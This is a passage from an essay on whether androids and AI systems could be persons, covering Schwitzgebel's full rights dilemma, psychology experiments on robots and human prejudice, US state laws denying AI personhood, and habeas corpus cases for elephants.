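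Rawls warns that a burden of proof is not enough by itself. He was discussing the idea that human equality is only a presumption that people should be treated alike unless someone gives a good reason not to. He points out that slave and caste systems could satisfy this requirement because it does not limit what counts as a good reason. It also does not specify which beings the presumption covers. A presumption for androids would have the same gaps. The law would have to specify, for instance, that evidence of a missing ability can defeat a claim but that being made of metal cannot. It would also have to fix the burden in advance so that an official could not raise it whenever a claimant came close to meeting it.

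The presumption also could not cover everything that says it is a person. A programmer can make a chatbot say so, and the claim is weak evidence when a machine learned the words from people. A claimant might therefore first have to produce some evidence that its designers could not easily have faked, such as commitments it kept for years even when they interfered with its other aims. Anyone who wanted to treat it as property would then bear the burden of proof. Under the union rule, human beings would not need to produce any evidence, and no evidence about their abilities could count against them.

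Some claimants cannot speak for themselves. Furlan quotes the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who observes that small children have rights they may not understand, and that representatives can claim those rights for them. The android in the warehouse would need a representative too, and so would a machine that had never learned a human language. The company that owns such a machine would be a poor choice, since it would have the most to lose if the claim succeeded.

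## Does a broader line cost human beings anything?

Giving androids the benefit of the doubt makes sense only if wrongly including a non-person does limited harm. Human beings would bear most of that harm. Protecting something that feels nothing could leave people unrescued, reduce their political power or stop them from switching off a dangerous machine.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, weighs this harm to human beings against the harm of leaving the machines out. He calls a machine's personhood *debatable* if it is reasonable to think that the machine might be a person and also reasonable to think that it might fall far short. In his example, Robot Alpha tells you that it is as conscious as you are and has hopes, plans and a sense of right and wrong. It may have an inner life as rich as yours, or no more of one than a toaster has.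 Ruth is a borderline case halfway through her operations, whereas Robot Alpha may be fully a person or not one at all, and nobody can tell which.

If people underestimate such machines and refuse them full rights, they will do wrong to persons, possibly billions of them. The law treats machines as property by default, so the first artificial persons would probably belong to their makers, who could delete them. If people overestimate the machines and grant them full rights, they will sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice. Schwitzgebel calls this the *full rights dilemma*.

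Schwitzgebel doesn't think "it's probably only a machine" is much of an excuse. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that an AI system is a person. Keeping it running costs ten dollars a month, and its owner would rather spend the money on a film subscription. He compares deleting it to rolling a die to get the films, when somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on 1. Few people would roll, but refusing costs only ten dollars, and the choice is much harder when human lives are at stake on both sides.

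### Six robots and five people

Schwitzgebel imagines a fire with six robots of debatable personhood in one room and five human beings in another. A rescuer can reach only one room. If she treats the robots as the full equals of human beings, she ought to save the robots and let the people die.

Suppose instead that she bases her choice on probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the robots are persons and *n* the number of robots. Leaving the robots to burn loses *np* persons on average, so a rescuer who wants to lose as few persons as possible should save the robots only if *np* is greater than 5.

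| Probability that the robots are persons | Expected loss if six robots burn | Expected loss if 100 robots burn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 persons | 1 person |
| 5% | 0.3 persons | 5 persons |
| 15% | 0.9 persons | 15 persons |
| 50% | 3 persons | 50 persons |
| 90% | 5.4 persons | 90 persons |

To save six robots instead of the human beings, she would need to be more than 83 per cent sure that the robots were persons. If she were 15 per cent sure, she should save the human beings unless there were at least 34 robots.

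These averages don't show whether the robots' chances of being persons are linked. If all 100 robots are the same model, then probably either all of them are persons or none are. A rescuer who saves them on a 15 per cent chance that they are persons has an 85 per cent chance of letting five people die to save a hundred appliances. If each robot had a separate 15 per cent chance, she would almost certainly save more than five persons. The expected number of persons among the robots is 15 in both cases, but someone could reasonably refuse the first gamble and accept the second. Androids from one factory would usually present the first gamble.

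Counting robots as persons also doesn't settle whom to rescue from the fire as directly as it seems to. A rescuer might favour human beings without denying that the robots are persons, just as a mother may rescue her own daughter first. A public fire brigade would find that preference harder to defend, because it owes everyone the same service.

Schwitzgebel considers a compromise in which a machine with a 15 per cent chance of being a person gets 15 per cent of a person's weight in rescues and 15 per cent of a vote. He finds it unsatisfactory because it makes the machines second-class citizens if they are persons. If they are not, people will still die whenever enough machines need rescuing instead, and a large population of machines could still swing elections.

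He is right that the compromise does not resolve the dilemma, but no policy can rule out both mistakes. A better compromise would demand stronger evidence for rights that place a greater burden on human beings, such as a vote, instead of shrinking every right to 15 per cent.

A broader line can also make people less safe. Engineers may want to test a powerful AI system by watching how it behaves in an artificial environment that it takes for the real world. Schwitzgebel observes that if the system is a person, the test deceives it and invades its privacy, as happens to the man in the film *The Truman Show* whose home town is secretly a television set. People who gave machines full freedom too casually might also be unable to turn off one that had become dangerous. These risks are a strong reason to be careful about what follows from personhood, but they don't show that a dangerous machine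 is not a person, since societies already detain dangerous human beings without denying that they are persons.

Even a status well below personhood for machines could burden people. In California, someone who tortures or kills a dog can go to prison for up to three years. If the law gave some machines similar protection, an owner might face prison for deleting a program. Schwitzgebel thinks we should be very confident that a machine is conscious before punishing anyone for this. But if lawmakers wait for such confidence, they will be following the most cautious theories of consciousness, and any machines that can suffer will go unprotected if those theories are wrong.

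To avoid this problem, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose not building machines whose status is unclear. Under their *Design Policy of the Excluded Middle*, engineers should build only machines that are clearly not persons or machines that clearly are, and treat the latter as persons. Schwitzgebel admits that this could block very valuable technology for as long as scientists disagree about consciousness, and that it would require an unlikely degree of cooperation among companies and governments. The policy also doesn't cover how to treat machines of unclear status that already exist.

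### Whose interests would robot rights serve?

Some critics think even the debate does harm. Birhane and van Dijk, in *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, argue that it diverts moral philosophy from the oppressive use of AI against vulnerable people. Their earlier paper, *Robot Rights?* (2020), describes a polarised field in which some people want robots to have rights equal to those of human beings and others regard them as objects that should be our slaves. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson stated the second view in the title of a 2010 chapter, "Robots should be slaves". The word "slaves" does no harm to robots that are only tools, but if robots are persons, slavery is exactly the wrong that Schwitzgebel fears.

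Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that could be granted or denied rights. They want ethics to focus on limiting machines, because machines already harm the most marginalised people. They think the closest legal parallel to robot rights is corporate rights, which they say have mainly helped owners of capital weaken the rights of workers, consumers and voters. They call robot rights a "smoke screen" that could shield today's AI industry from legal accountability.

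The first objection assumes an answer to the question in dispute, at least about androids that nobody has built yet. The legal objection is stronger, but it depends on who can exercise the right. If an android had a right not to be sold or deleted, its manufacturer would lose property, so a company with a million androids would have good reason to oppose their personhood. But the critics' fears would be realized if the company could exercise the android's right on its behalf, or make the android liable for the company's mistakes.

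If the law forbade people to delete an AI companion that might be a person, the owner would have to keep paying ten dollars a month, and whoever collected the money would have a reason to make the companion seem as much like a person as possible. Schwitzgebel's die therefore needs a further rule about who pays for a machine's upkeep. Charging the company that chose to make a machine that might be a person would be fairer than charging the customer, and would give the company a reason not to make one.

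One answer to the charge of distraction is that caring about one group need not leave less concern for the rest. In 1874 a New York charity worker trying to rescue a badly beaten girl sought help from Henry Bergh, the founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Bergh's lawyer took the case, and the two men then helped found a society to protect children.

One episode can't show that this usually happens, and the answer is more convincing for sympathy than for time and money. A parliament that spends a month on androids has a month less to spend on warehouse workers. Schwitzgebel himself expects, with regret, that some people may come to treat robots as moral equals while large groups of humans remain neglected. It would take experiments to find out whether concern for machines would make that neglect worse.

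### Robots as a common outsider

Two teams of psychologists have tested how thinking about robots and AI affects people's attitudes to one another, and their results point in opposite directions. Both teams report many of their effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.2 is small. At 0.26, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 57 per cent of the time.

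In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reasoned that the differences between human groups might seem smaller when people compare humans with machines. In the first of their six studies, a survey of 181 people, those who felt more anxious about robots tended to show slightly less prejudice against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. That is only a correlation, so the other five studies were experiments.

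In one study, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking over more human jobs or that automation was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking jobs named fewer groups that made them anxious and fewer that they would refuse to live near (*d* = 0.22 for each). Nobody read a neutral article, so the article calling automation a myth might have caused the difference.

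In another study, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of these groups as doctors, politicians or partners for their children. Half also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they scored the human groups almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Having just imagined a robot in these roles, people might rate almost any human being more generously without becoming less prejudiced.

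A game about pay avoids this problem because it compares how people treated different human groups. Researchers asked 729 people to act as treasurer of an imaginary community and share out bonuses that averaged $100. When the community was entirely human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers. When it also included robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between white and Asian workers also shrank, but that change could easily be due to chance.

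The last two experiments tested whether robots made people identify more with humanity as a whole, and both found that they did. The first of these, with 583 people, found no overall change in prejudice, while the second, with 607, found an overall reduction. Across all six studies, Jackson and colleagues estimated the reduction in prejudice at *d* = 0.26.

The results may not carry over to an economy where robots take people's jobs. The same team found that among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger increases in open prejudice, partly because unemployment had risen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* likewise describes how automation has strained relations between native-born workers and immigrants by making them compete for jobs.

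In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, a newspaper article about their experiments, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compare robots to the invaders in the film *Independence Day*, whose attack unites the people of Earth. They think people will always divide the world into "us" and "them", but can change whom they include. If so, a broad line that made androids part of "us" might take away the common outsider that had brought human beings together. The pay game gives some reason to doubt this, because the gap narrowed even though the researchers told players that the robots had "relatively equal status". But every player who saw robots got that description, so the game can't show what difference equal status made.

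### Machines that seem to feel

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) predicted that people would think less of human beings after meeting a machine that seemed to have feelings. When people see a machine as similar to a human being, they rate the two closer together. They credit the machine with more of a mind than before, but because they still think it has less of one than a human being, they credit human beings with less.

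In the first study, 195 people watched the same two-legged robot either dancing or running an obstacle course. They then rated their support for three ways a company might treat its workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, or tracking their every movement with a wristband. People who had seen the dance attributed more of a mind to the robot and supported these measures more (*d* = 0.38). Even so, their average support was only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

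A study of 651 people suggests that an AI's apparent feelings affect how people see each other more than its intelligence does. People who read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions afterwards attributed less humanity to other people than those who read about a program that analysed surveys (*d* = 0.21). Reading about an AI that made sophisticated medical diagnoses had no such effect.

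Two further studies asked people to place AI and human beings on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human being. Among 280 people, those who read that AI could understand and "feel" emotions rated an average person at 78, while those who read that it could not gave a rating of 83 (*d* = 0.27). After everyone had read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65 per cent of the first group chose an Amazon gift card over one from another shop, compared with 52 per cent of the second. Enthusiasm for technology may partly explain this difference.

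The other study involved 331 people and a customer-service assistant. When the assistant seemed sensitive to customers' emotions, people rated human operators slightly lower (*d* = 0.23) than when it only summarised customers' details. They were also less likely to give up a 25-cent bonus to support the operators' mental health (37 per cent did, compared with 50 per cent). This evidence is more persuasive because people gave up real money, though some may have thought that operators with such a capable assistant needed less help.

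*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* also reports, from four studies, that people who were more inclined to see human traits in objects were more inclined to deny them to other people. This is a correlation, and Kim and McGill's experiments are better evidence that one causes the other, but they found small effects and measured them within minutes. Rating people as less human also does not necessarily mean treating them worse, since, as Manne argues, people often abuse those they fully recognise as human.

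The two sets of findings are compatible. Prejudice is a difference in how people regard human groups, so if ratings of every group fell by five points, prejudice would not increase, but people would think less of human beings in general. The teams also presented machines differently. Jackson and colleagues mostly made robots stand out as a separate group, whereas Kim and McGill made them seem emotionally like us.

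One of Kim and McGill's experiments, with 451 people, supports this explanation. The dancing robot again led people to attribute less humanity to others (*d* = 0.32), but the effect reversed when the researchers added that the robot could see infrared and X-rays (*d* = −0.37). LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) concludes that companies should emphasise how AI differs from people and remind customers when they are dealing with a human.

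That advice need not count against a broad line. Under the threshold rule, a machine could be a person because of its abilities, however little it resembled a human being, and people could recognise it as a person while still seeing clearly how it differed from them. Those differences might be harder to keep in mind with a realistic android. Kim and McGill deliberately left such androids out of their studies. They suggest that a robot with human skin and hair might make people feel threatened and so value other human beings more.

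Neither team tested what happens when people grant machines legal or moral standing, or refuse it. The participants watched a robot dance or read about its abilities, but nobody told them it had rights. The law could treat a machine as property even if people believe it has feelings, or protect one that most people find cold. Refusing machines standing might also harm human beings. Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and owners who learned to ignore an android's pleas might change in the same way. To find out, researchers could describe the same android to everyone, tell half of them that the courts had recognised it as a person and the rest that the courts had refused, and then compare how the two groups treated human beings.

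## How are lawmakers and courts drawing the line?

Several American states have passed laws to stop machines from becoming legal persons. These laws determine which rights and duties a state will recognise, but they can't determine whether an android is morally a person. If the state treats an android as property, its owner may lawfully sell or dismantle it, even if philosophers conclude that it is a person.

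### Two drafts in Tennessee

Tennessee's legislature considered two ways of writing such a law. In February 2025 two Republicans, Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, proposed defining human beings by species. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849* (2025) defines a "human being" as "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", including an unborn one from fertilisation onwards, and a "natural person" likewise as a living member of the species. It defines "life" as the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, including the capacity for growth and reproduction. The bill excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from "person", "life" and "natural person", but still counts corporations as persons.

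According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate amended the bill on 6 April 2026, dropping the three new definitions and keeping only the rule that "person", as the state's code uses the word, does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The Senate passed the amended bill by 26 votes to 6, and the House followed two days later by 93 to 2. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, lists the result as Public Chapter 781, with a caption that matches the amendment. Some guides are out of date. The law firm Orrick, for example, still describes an act that also covers "human being", "life" and "natural person".

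The first draft defined a natural person exactly, while the enacted law only specifies what cannot be a legal person. It excludes machines, but a river does not become a person just because it isn't a machine.

Neither version would deny personhood to a man with a pacemaker or a woman on a ventilator, because both are living members of the species and neither is a machine. However, many living people cannot reproduce, so the first draft's definition of life needs a generous reading. A court would presumably have treated reproduction as typical of living things rather than required of each individual.

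The drafts differ more over Ruth, the imaginary patient whose surgeons replace her whole body with synthetic parts. Under the first draft, she would stop being a natural person once she was no longer biologically alive, even if she still talked and thought as before. Under the enacted rule, the state would have to argue that she had become a machine. Her lawyer could answer that the legislature meant manufactured devices, not a patient who had been a person all her life. The words "any type of machine" would help the state, but the outcome would be less certain than under the first draft.

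An android made of living tissue would also have a better chance under the enacted rule. A court would probably not count it as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but a body grown from cells is not obviously a machine. If it had a manufactured brain unit, like the androids in Dick's novel, the court would have to decide whether the whole android counted as computer hardware or only its brain unit did.

The enacted rule seems better for real patients because it leaves their status unchanged and avoids a dispute about embryos that has little to do with machines. Its weakness is that it does not guarantee that every living human being is a person, so any such guarantee has to come from elsewhere in the law.

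### Denying rights and denying minds

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI legal personhood. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, discusses these laws together, but some of them also declare that AI has no consciousness or feelings, which is a different kind of claim.

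| State | What the measure denies AI | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Legal personhood | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Legal personhood | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Legal personhood | Enacted in 2024, then challenged in court |
| Tennessee | Legal personhood | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Legal personhood | Passed the House, 94 to 2, in March 2026 |
| Missouri | Legal personhood and sentience | Heard by a Senate committee in March 2026 |
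| Ohio | Legal personhood, consciousness and self-awareness | Pending in 2026 |

A legislature has the authority to decide who can own property or sue, but its vote can't change whether a machine feels anything. Rost himself says that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, so the Ohio and Missouri declarations may well be true of today's systems, but they also apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

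A state that denies machines personhood can still protect them from cruelty, as it protects dogs, which are not legal persons either. But if the state has also declared that no machine is sentient, anyone who proposes such protection must first get that declaration repealed. Ohio and Missouri would therefore rule out moral status as well as personhood, at least for legal purposes.

Many of these laws were not mainly about AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* calls Idaho's law the first in the country to deny AI personhood, but the law also denies it to animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's law also excludes land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. Campaigners there had hoped legal personhood might help get water to the shrinking Great Salt Lake. A Washington State legislator proposed a similar bill three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River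 legal rights. Rost reports that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, and concludes that most of these states never debated AI consciousness as a separate issue.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that the debates in Idaho and Utah share the rationale that only members of *Homo sapiens* should be legal persons, because including anything else dilutes human rights. Dilution is plausible for votes, since each counts for less when there are more of them, but much less plausible for the right not to be killed, since a woman loses none of that right when someone else gains it.

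### Who answers for the accident?

The most practical reason sponsors give for denying AI personhood is to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker blames the technology for a crash. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The concern crosses party lines. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a Democrat's plan to bar anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

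The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* mentions chatbots that ran for office, robots that companies appointed as chief executives, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. Pody, a sponsor of the Tennessee bill, also wanted to separate machines from "God-created life", and the sponsor in Ohio appealed to God's image.

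Recognizing androids as persons would not by itself let companies escape blame, though the worry that it might is reasonable. A delivery driver is a person, and her employer may still have to pay if she hits a cyclist while working. A legislature could apply the same rule to androids. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defective car without a declaration that the car is not a person.

Separate legal personhood becomes more dangerous when the new person has no money. If a company transferred its delivery robots to an AI system that the law treated as their owner, a cyclist injured by one might have a claim against the system, which owned little, and none against the company. Businesses already use subsidiaries in a similar way, since shareholders ordinarily risk only what they have invested. A ban on AI personhood prevents companies from shifting liability to AI systems in this way, but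 they can still use subsidiaries.

Software might also act through a corporation. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow someone to set up a company with no human members and let a program control it. Tennessee's law would not clearly prevent that, because the company would be the legal person and the program would only make its decisions. Missouri's bill goes further and would forbid an AI system from owning property, marrying, or managing or directing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

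The Missouri bill would also make the owner or user responsible for any harm AI causes, though developers would have to provide safety mechanisms. This could be hard on people who depend on machines. If a paralysed man's self-driving wheelchair knocked someone over because of a software fault, he could be liable as its owner and user, even though he had no way to find the fault. For him, the liability rule matters far more than the definition of a person. Placing the first responsibility on whoever designed the chair would better serve the sponsors' own purpose.

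### Persons for convenience

Corporations show why legal status need not follow moral status. A corporation can own a factory, sign a contract and appear in court. These powers are useful because thousands of shareholders would otherwise have to sign every lease. If a court dissolves a corporation, it may wrong the employees or the investors, but few people think it wrongs the corporation itself.

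The law can also confer limited personhood. The animal-rights lawyer Davis points out in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that Utah treats pets like legal persons for one narrow purpose, to ensure that money someone leaves for their care is spent on that care.

The law can also deny full legal personhood to someone who is a person in the moral sense. American slave states treated enslaved people as property and denied them nearly all rights, yet imposed legal duties on them and prosecuted them for crimes.

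Corporations are legal persons for other people's convenience, so their status does not show that an android deserves legal personhood. Likewise, a statute that denies an android legal personhood is not evidence that destroying the android would be harmless. A legislature might have good reason to give a bank account to a machine that feels nothing. It might also have good reason to refuse one to a machine that feels a great deal, if the money would only help the machine's maker avoid paying for accidents.

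### Laws without an end date

Rost objects that none of the laws on his list has a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. None requires a scientific review or distinguishes present AI from future AI. He suggests that Oklahoma could have added a ten-year limit. Alternatively, a law could require legislators to reconsider if the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that understanding of AI minds had materially changed. His model is the United Kingdom, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops.

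Rost overstates the laws' effect when he says they close the question permanently, since legislators can repeal an ordinary statute. But repeal takes effort, and androids can't vote, so a mistaken exclusion could last for decades because nobody powerful wanted to correct it. A sunset clause would require the people who want to keep the exclusion to renew it. Letting the exclusion lapse would carry little risk, since a machine would still be property by default, though courts would be free to consider its claim to personhood.

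He also warns that the AI laws could discourage research. After Congress barred a federal health agency in 1996 from using its money to promote gun control, funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 per cent, although the research remained legal. Rost concedes that the AI laws don't restrict funding. The gun research case shows that officials can read more into a law than it contains, but there is no sign yet that they have done so with the AI laws.

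Utah's law forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies that can make rules or judge cases from recognising the listed entities as persons. In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an American organisation that sues on behalf of animals, asked a state court to strike the law down. It mainly argues that judges develop the *common law*, the law built up through their decisions, and that legislators breach the separation of powers by dictating the conclusions in advance.

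The State of Utah (2025) moved to dismiss the case in March, arguing that the organisation lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake of its own in the dispute, and that the case raised a political question for the elected branches. The Nonhuman Rights Project opposed the motion in April 2025, and Rost still described the case as pending about a year later.

The complaint goes too far in claiming that the law in effect denies every legal right to anything outside *Homo sapiens*, since Davis acknowledges that corporations are not on the list. The separation of powers argument may not succeed either, because legislatures often overrule judge-made law. The complaint is stronger as an objection about foresight, because legislators in 2024 told judges how to decide claims from machines that neither group had ever seen.

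### Can an elephant ask for release?

The lawmaker who wrote Utah's law cited the case of an elephant named Happy as one reason for it. The Nonhuman Rights Project had asked New York's courts to move her from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary, using *habeas corpus*, a procedure in which a judge makes a jailer justify holding someone. Most such cases depend on whether "person" can mean anything except a human being, so they are the closest courts have come to deciding whether androids can be persons.

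The organisation had earlier tried the procedure for chimpanzees. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to free Tommy, a caged chimpanzee, because legal persons have duties as well as rights and a chimpanzee cannot bear duties. Babies can't either, but the court answered in a footnote that human beings *collectively* have a unique ability to bear legal responsibility. It had started with a test of capacity, but it counted babies as persons because of their species.

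Seventeen philosophers criticised this reasoning in a 2018 brief on behalf of Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. They considered four possible grounds for personhood. They argued that species membership is an arbitrary moral boundary, and that a social contract turns persons into citizens but can't make anyone a person, because only persons can agree to one. Membership of a community might count, but Tommy and Kiko would then qualify, because they had lived among human beings and depended on them. The last ground was mental capacities such as autonomy and emotion. The philosophers argued that if judges set the threshold low enough to include human beings who cannot bear duties, chimpanzees would meet it too.

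Their brief is strongest against the court's reasoning about duties. A judge could avoid the problem by counting every human as a person, as the union rule does, but that would give no reason to exclude Tommy. The argument from community is weaker, because it would cover a family's dog as easily as a chimpanzee.

New York's highest court declined to hear the chimpanzees' appeal that year. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the outcome but doubted the reasoning. He thought one could argue that a chimpanzee is not a person, but wrote that "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing."

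Happy's case reached the same court in 2022. In a 2005 experiment, she repeatedly touched a white cross on her forehead that she could see only in a mirror, which many psychologists take as a sign of self-awareness. The court ruled against her by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. She warned that ruling for Happy could disrupt farming, medical research and animal ownership, and left any change to the legislature.

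Judge Rowan Wilson dissented, arguing that courts had used habeas corpus before to help those whom the law denied full rights. In 1772 an English court freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner was about to ship him to Jamaica. Somerset was a human being and Happy was an elephant, so the precedent does not prove that she should have won, but it does show that judges can ask whether someone's confinement is just before the law recognizes them as a full rights-holder.

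Judge Jenny Rivera based her dissent on autonomy, arguing that Happy could choose how to live and that the zoo prevented her from doing so, however well it fed her. "A gilded cage is still a cage," she wrote. Her reasoning would extend more readily than Wilson's to an android locked in a warehouse, because it depends on what confinement does to a being rather than on the history of habeas corpus.

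Happy died in May 2026 without leaving the zoo. In 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim for five elephants, holding that their intelligence made no difference because they were not human. A Los Angeles court likewise held that the procedure in California is only for humans, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026). A former justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court and a Harvard law professor wrote the article, and both think the ruling is misguided.

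Hawaii's Supreme Court is now considering the claim of two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari and Vaigai. An appeals court ruled against them in January 2026. According to Sud.ua's *Can Elephants Obtain Human Rights*, Judge Keith Hiraoka reasoned that the common law has traditionally kept "person" and "animal" apart, for instance by treating animals as property that can be stolen. That history is accurate, but it can't by itself show that the two categories should stay apart, because enslaved people were once treated as property that could be stolen too.

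At the hearing on 9 November 2026, the elephants' lawyer cited self-awareness, empathy, long-term memory and theory of mind (the ability to attribute thoughts to others). Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* reports that Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a slippery slope and said the court would need "reasonable parameters". She asked whether the right would stop at mammals or extend to octopuses, reptiles and insects. The city's lawyer said the law protects human liberty and animal welfare separately.

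Justice Todd Eddins raised a harder case for the city. According to Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă*, which relays a New York Times account, he asked about the Great Gazoo, an intelligent alien in the cartoon *The Flintstones*. If people held such a being captive, could it ask a court for its freedom? A judge who limits the procedure to *Homo sapiens* has to say no, even if the alien argues its own case. Saying yes means accepting that a petitioner need not be human, and then explaining which abilities are enough. McKenna's slippery slope is a reason to choose those abilities carefully, but it would be odd to exclude the alien just to avoid including insects.

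### The X-Men at customs

Another American court had to decide whether something represented a human being, though only to calculate a tax. In *Toy Biz v. United States* (2003), the Court of International Trade considered plastic figures of the X-Men, comic-book heroes whose genetic mutations give them unusual powers. Importers paid 12 per cent on dolls that represented only human beings, but 6.8 per cent on toys that represented non-human creatures. The government said the figures were dolls, while Toy Biz, which imported them, said they were not human and asked for the lower rate.

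Judge Judith Barzilay examined the figures and agreed with the company. Many had features such as claws, tentacles, wings or robotic limbs, and their shapes and costumes suggested superhuman powers. The Kingpin, a Spider-Man villain, looks like an enormous man in a suit and has no superhuman powers. Barzilay decided that he did not represent a human being either, because of his tiny head, huge hands and place in a fantastic story.

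This would be a terrible general test of humanity. A real person may have a robotic arm or unusually large hands. The X-Men stories are largely about mutants who suffer because others refuse to see them as fully human. Many of these mutants have human parents, so they are human by ancestry.

But Barzilay was classifying toys. It makes sense to examine appearance when deciding what a toy represents, and a mistake would have cost either side about five cents per dollar of imported toys. The importer's choice of argument is more relevant to androids. Toy Biz denied that its heroes were human because that was cheaper, and an android's manufacturer would probably also take whichever view of its product cost it less.
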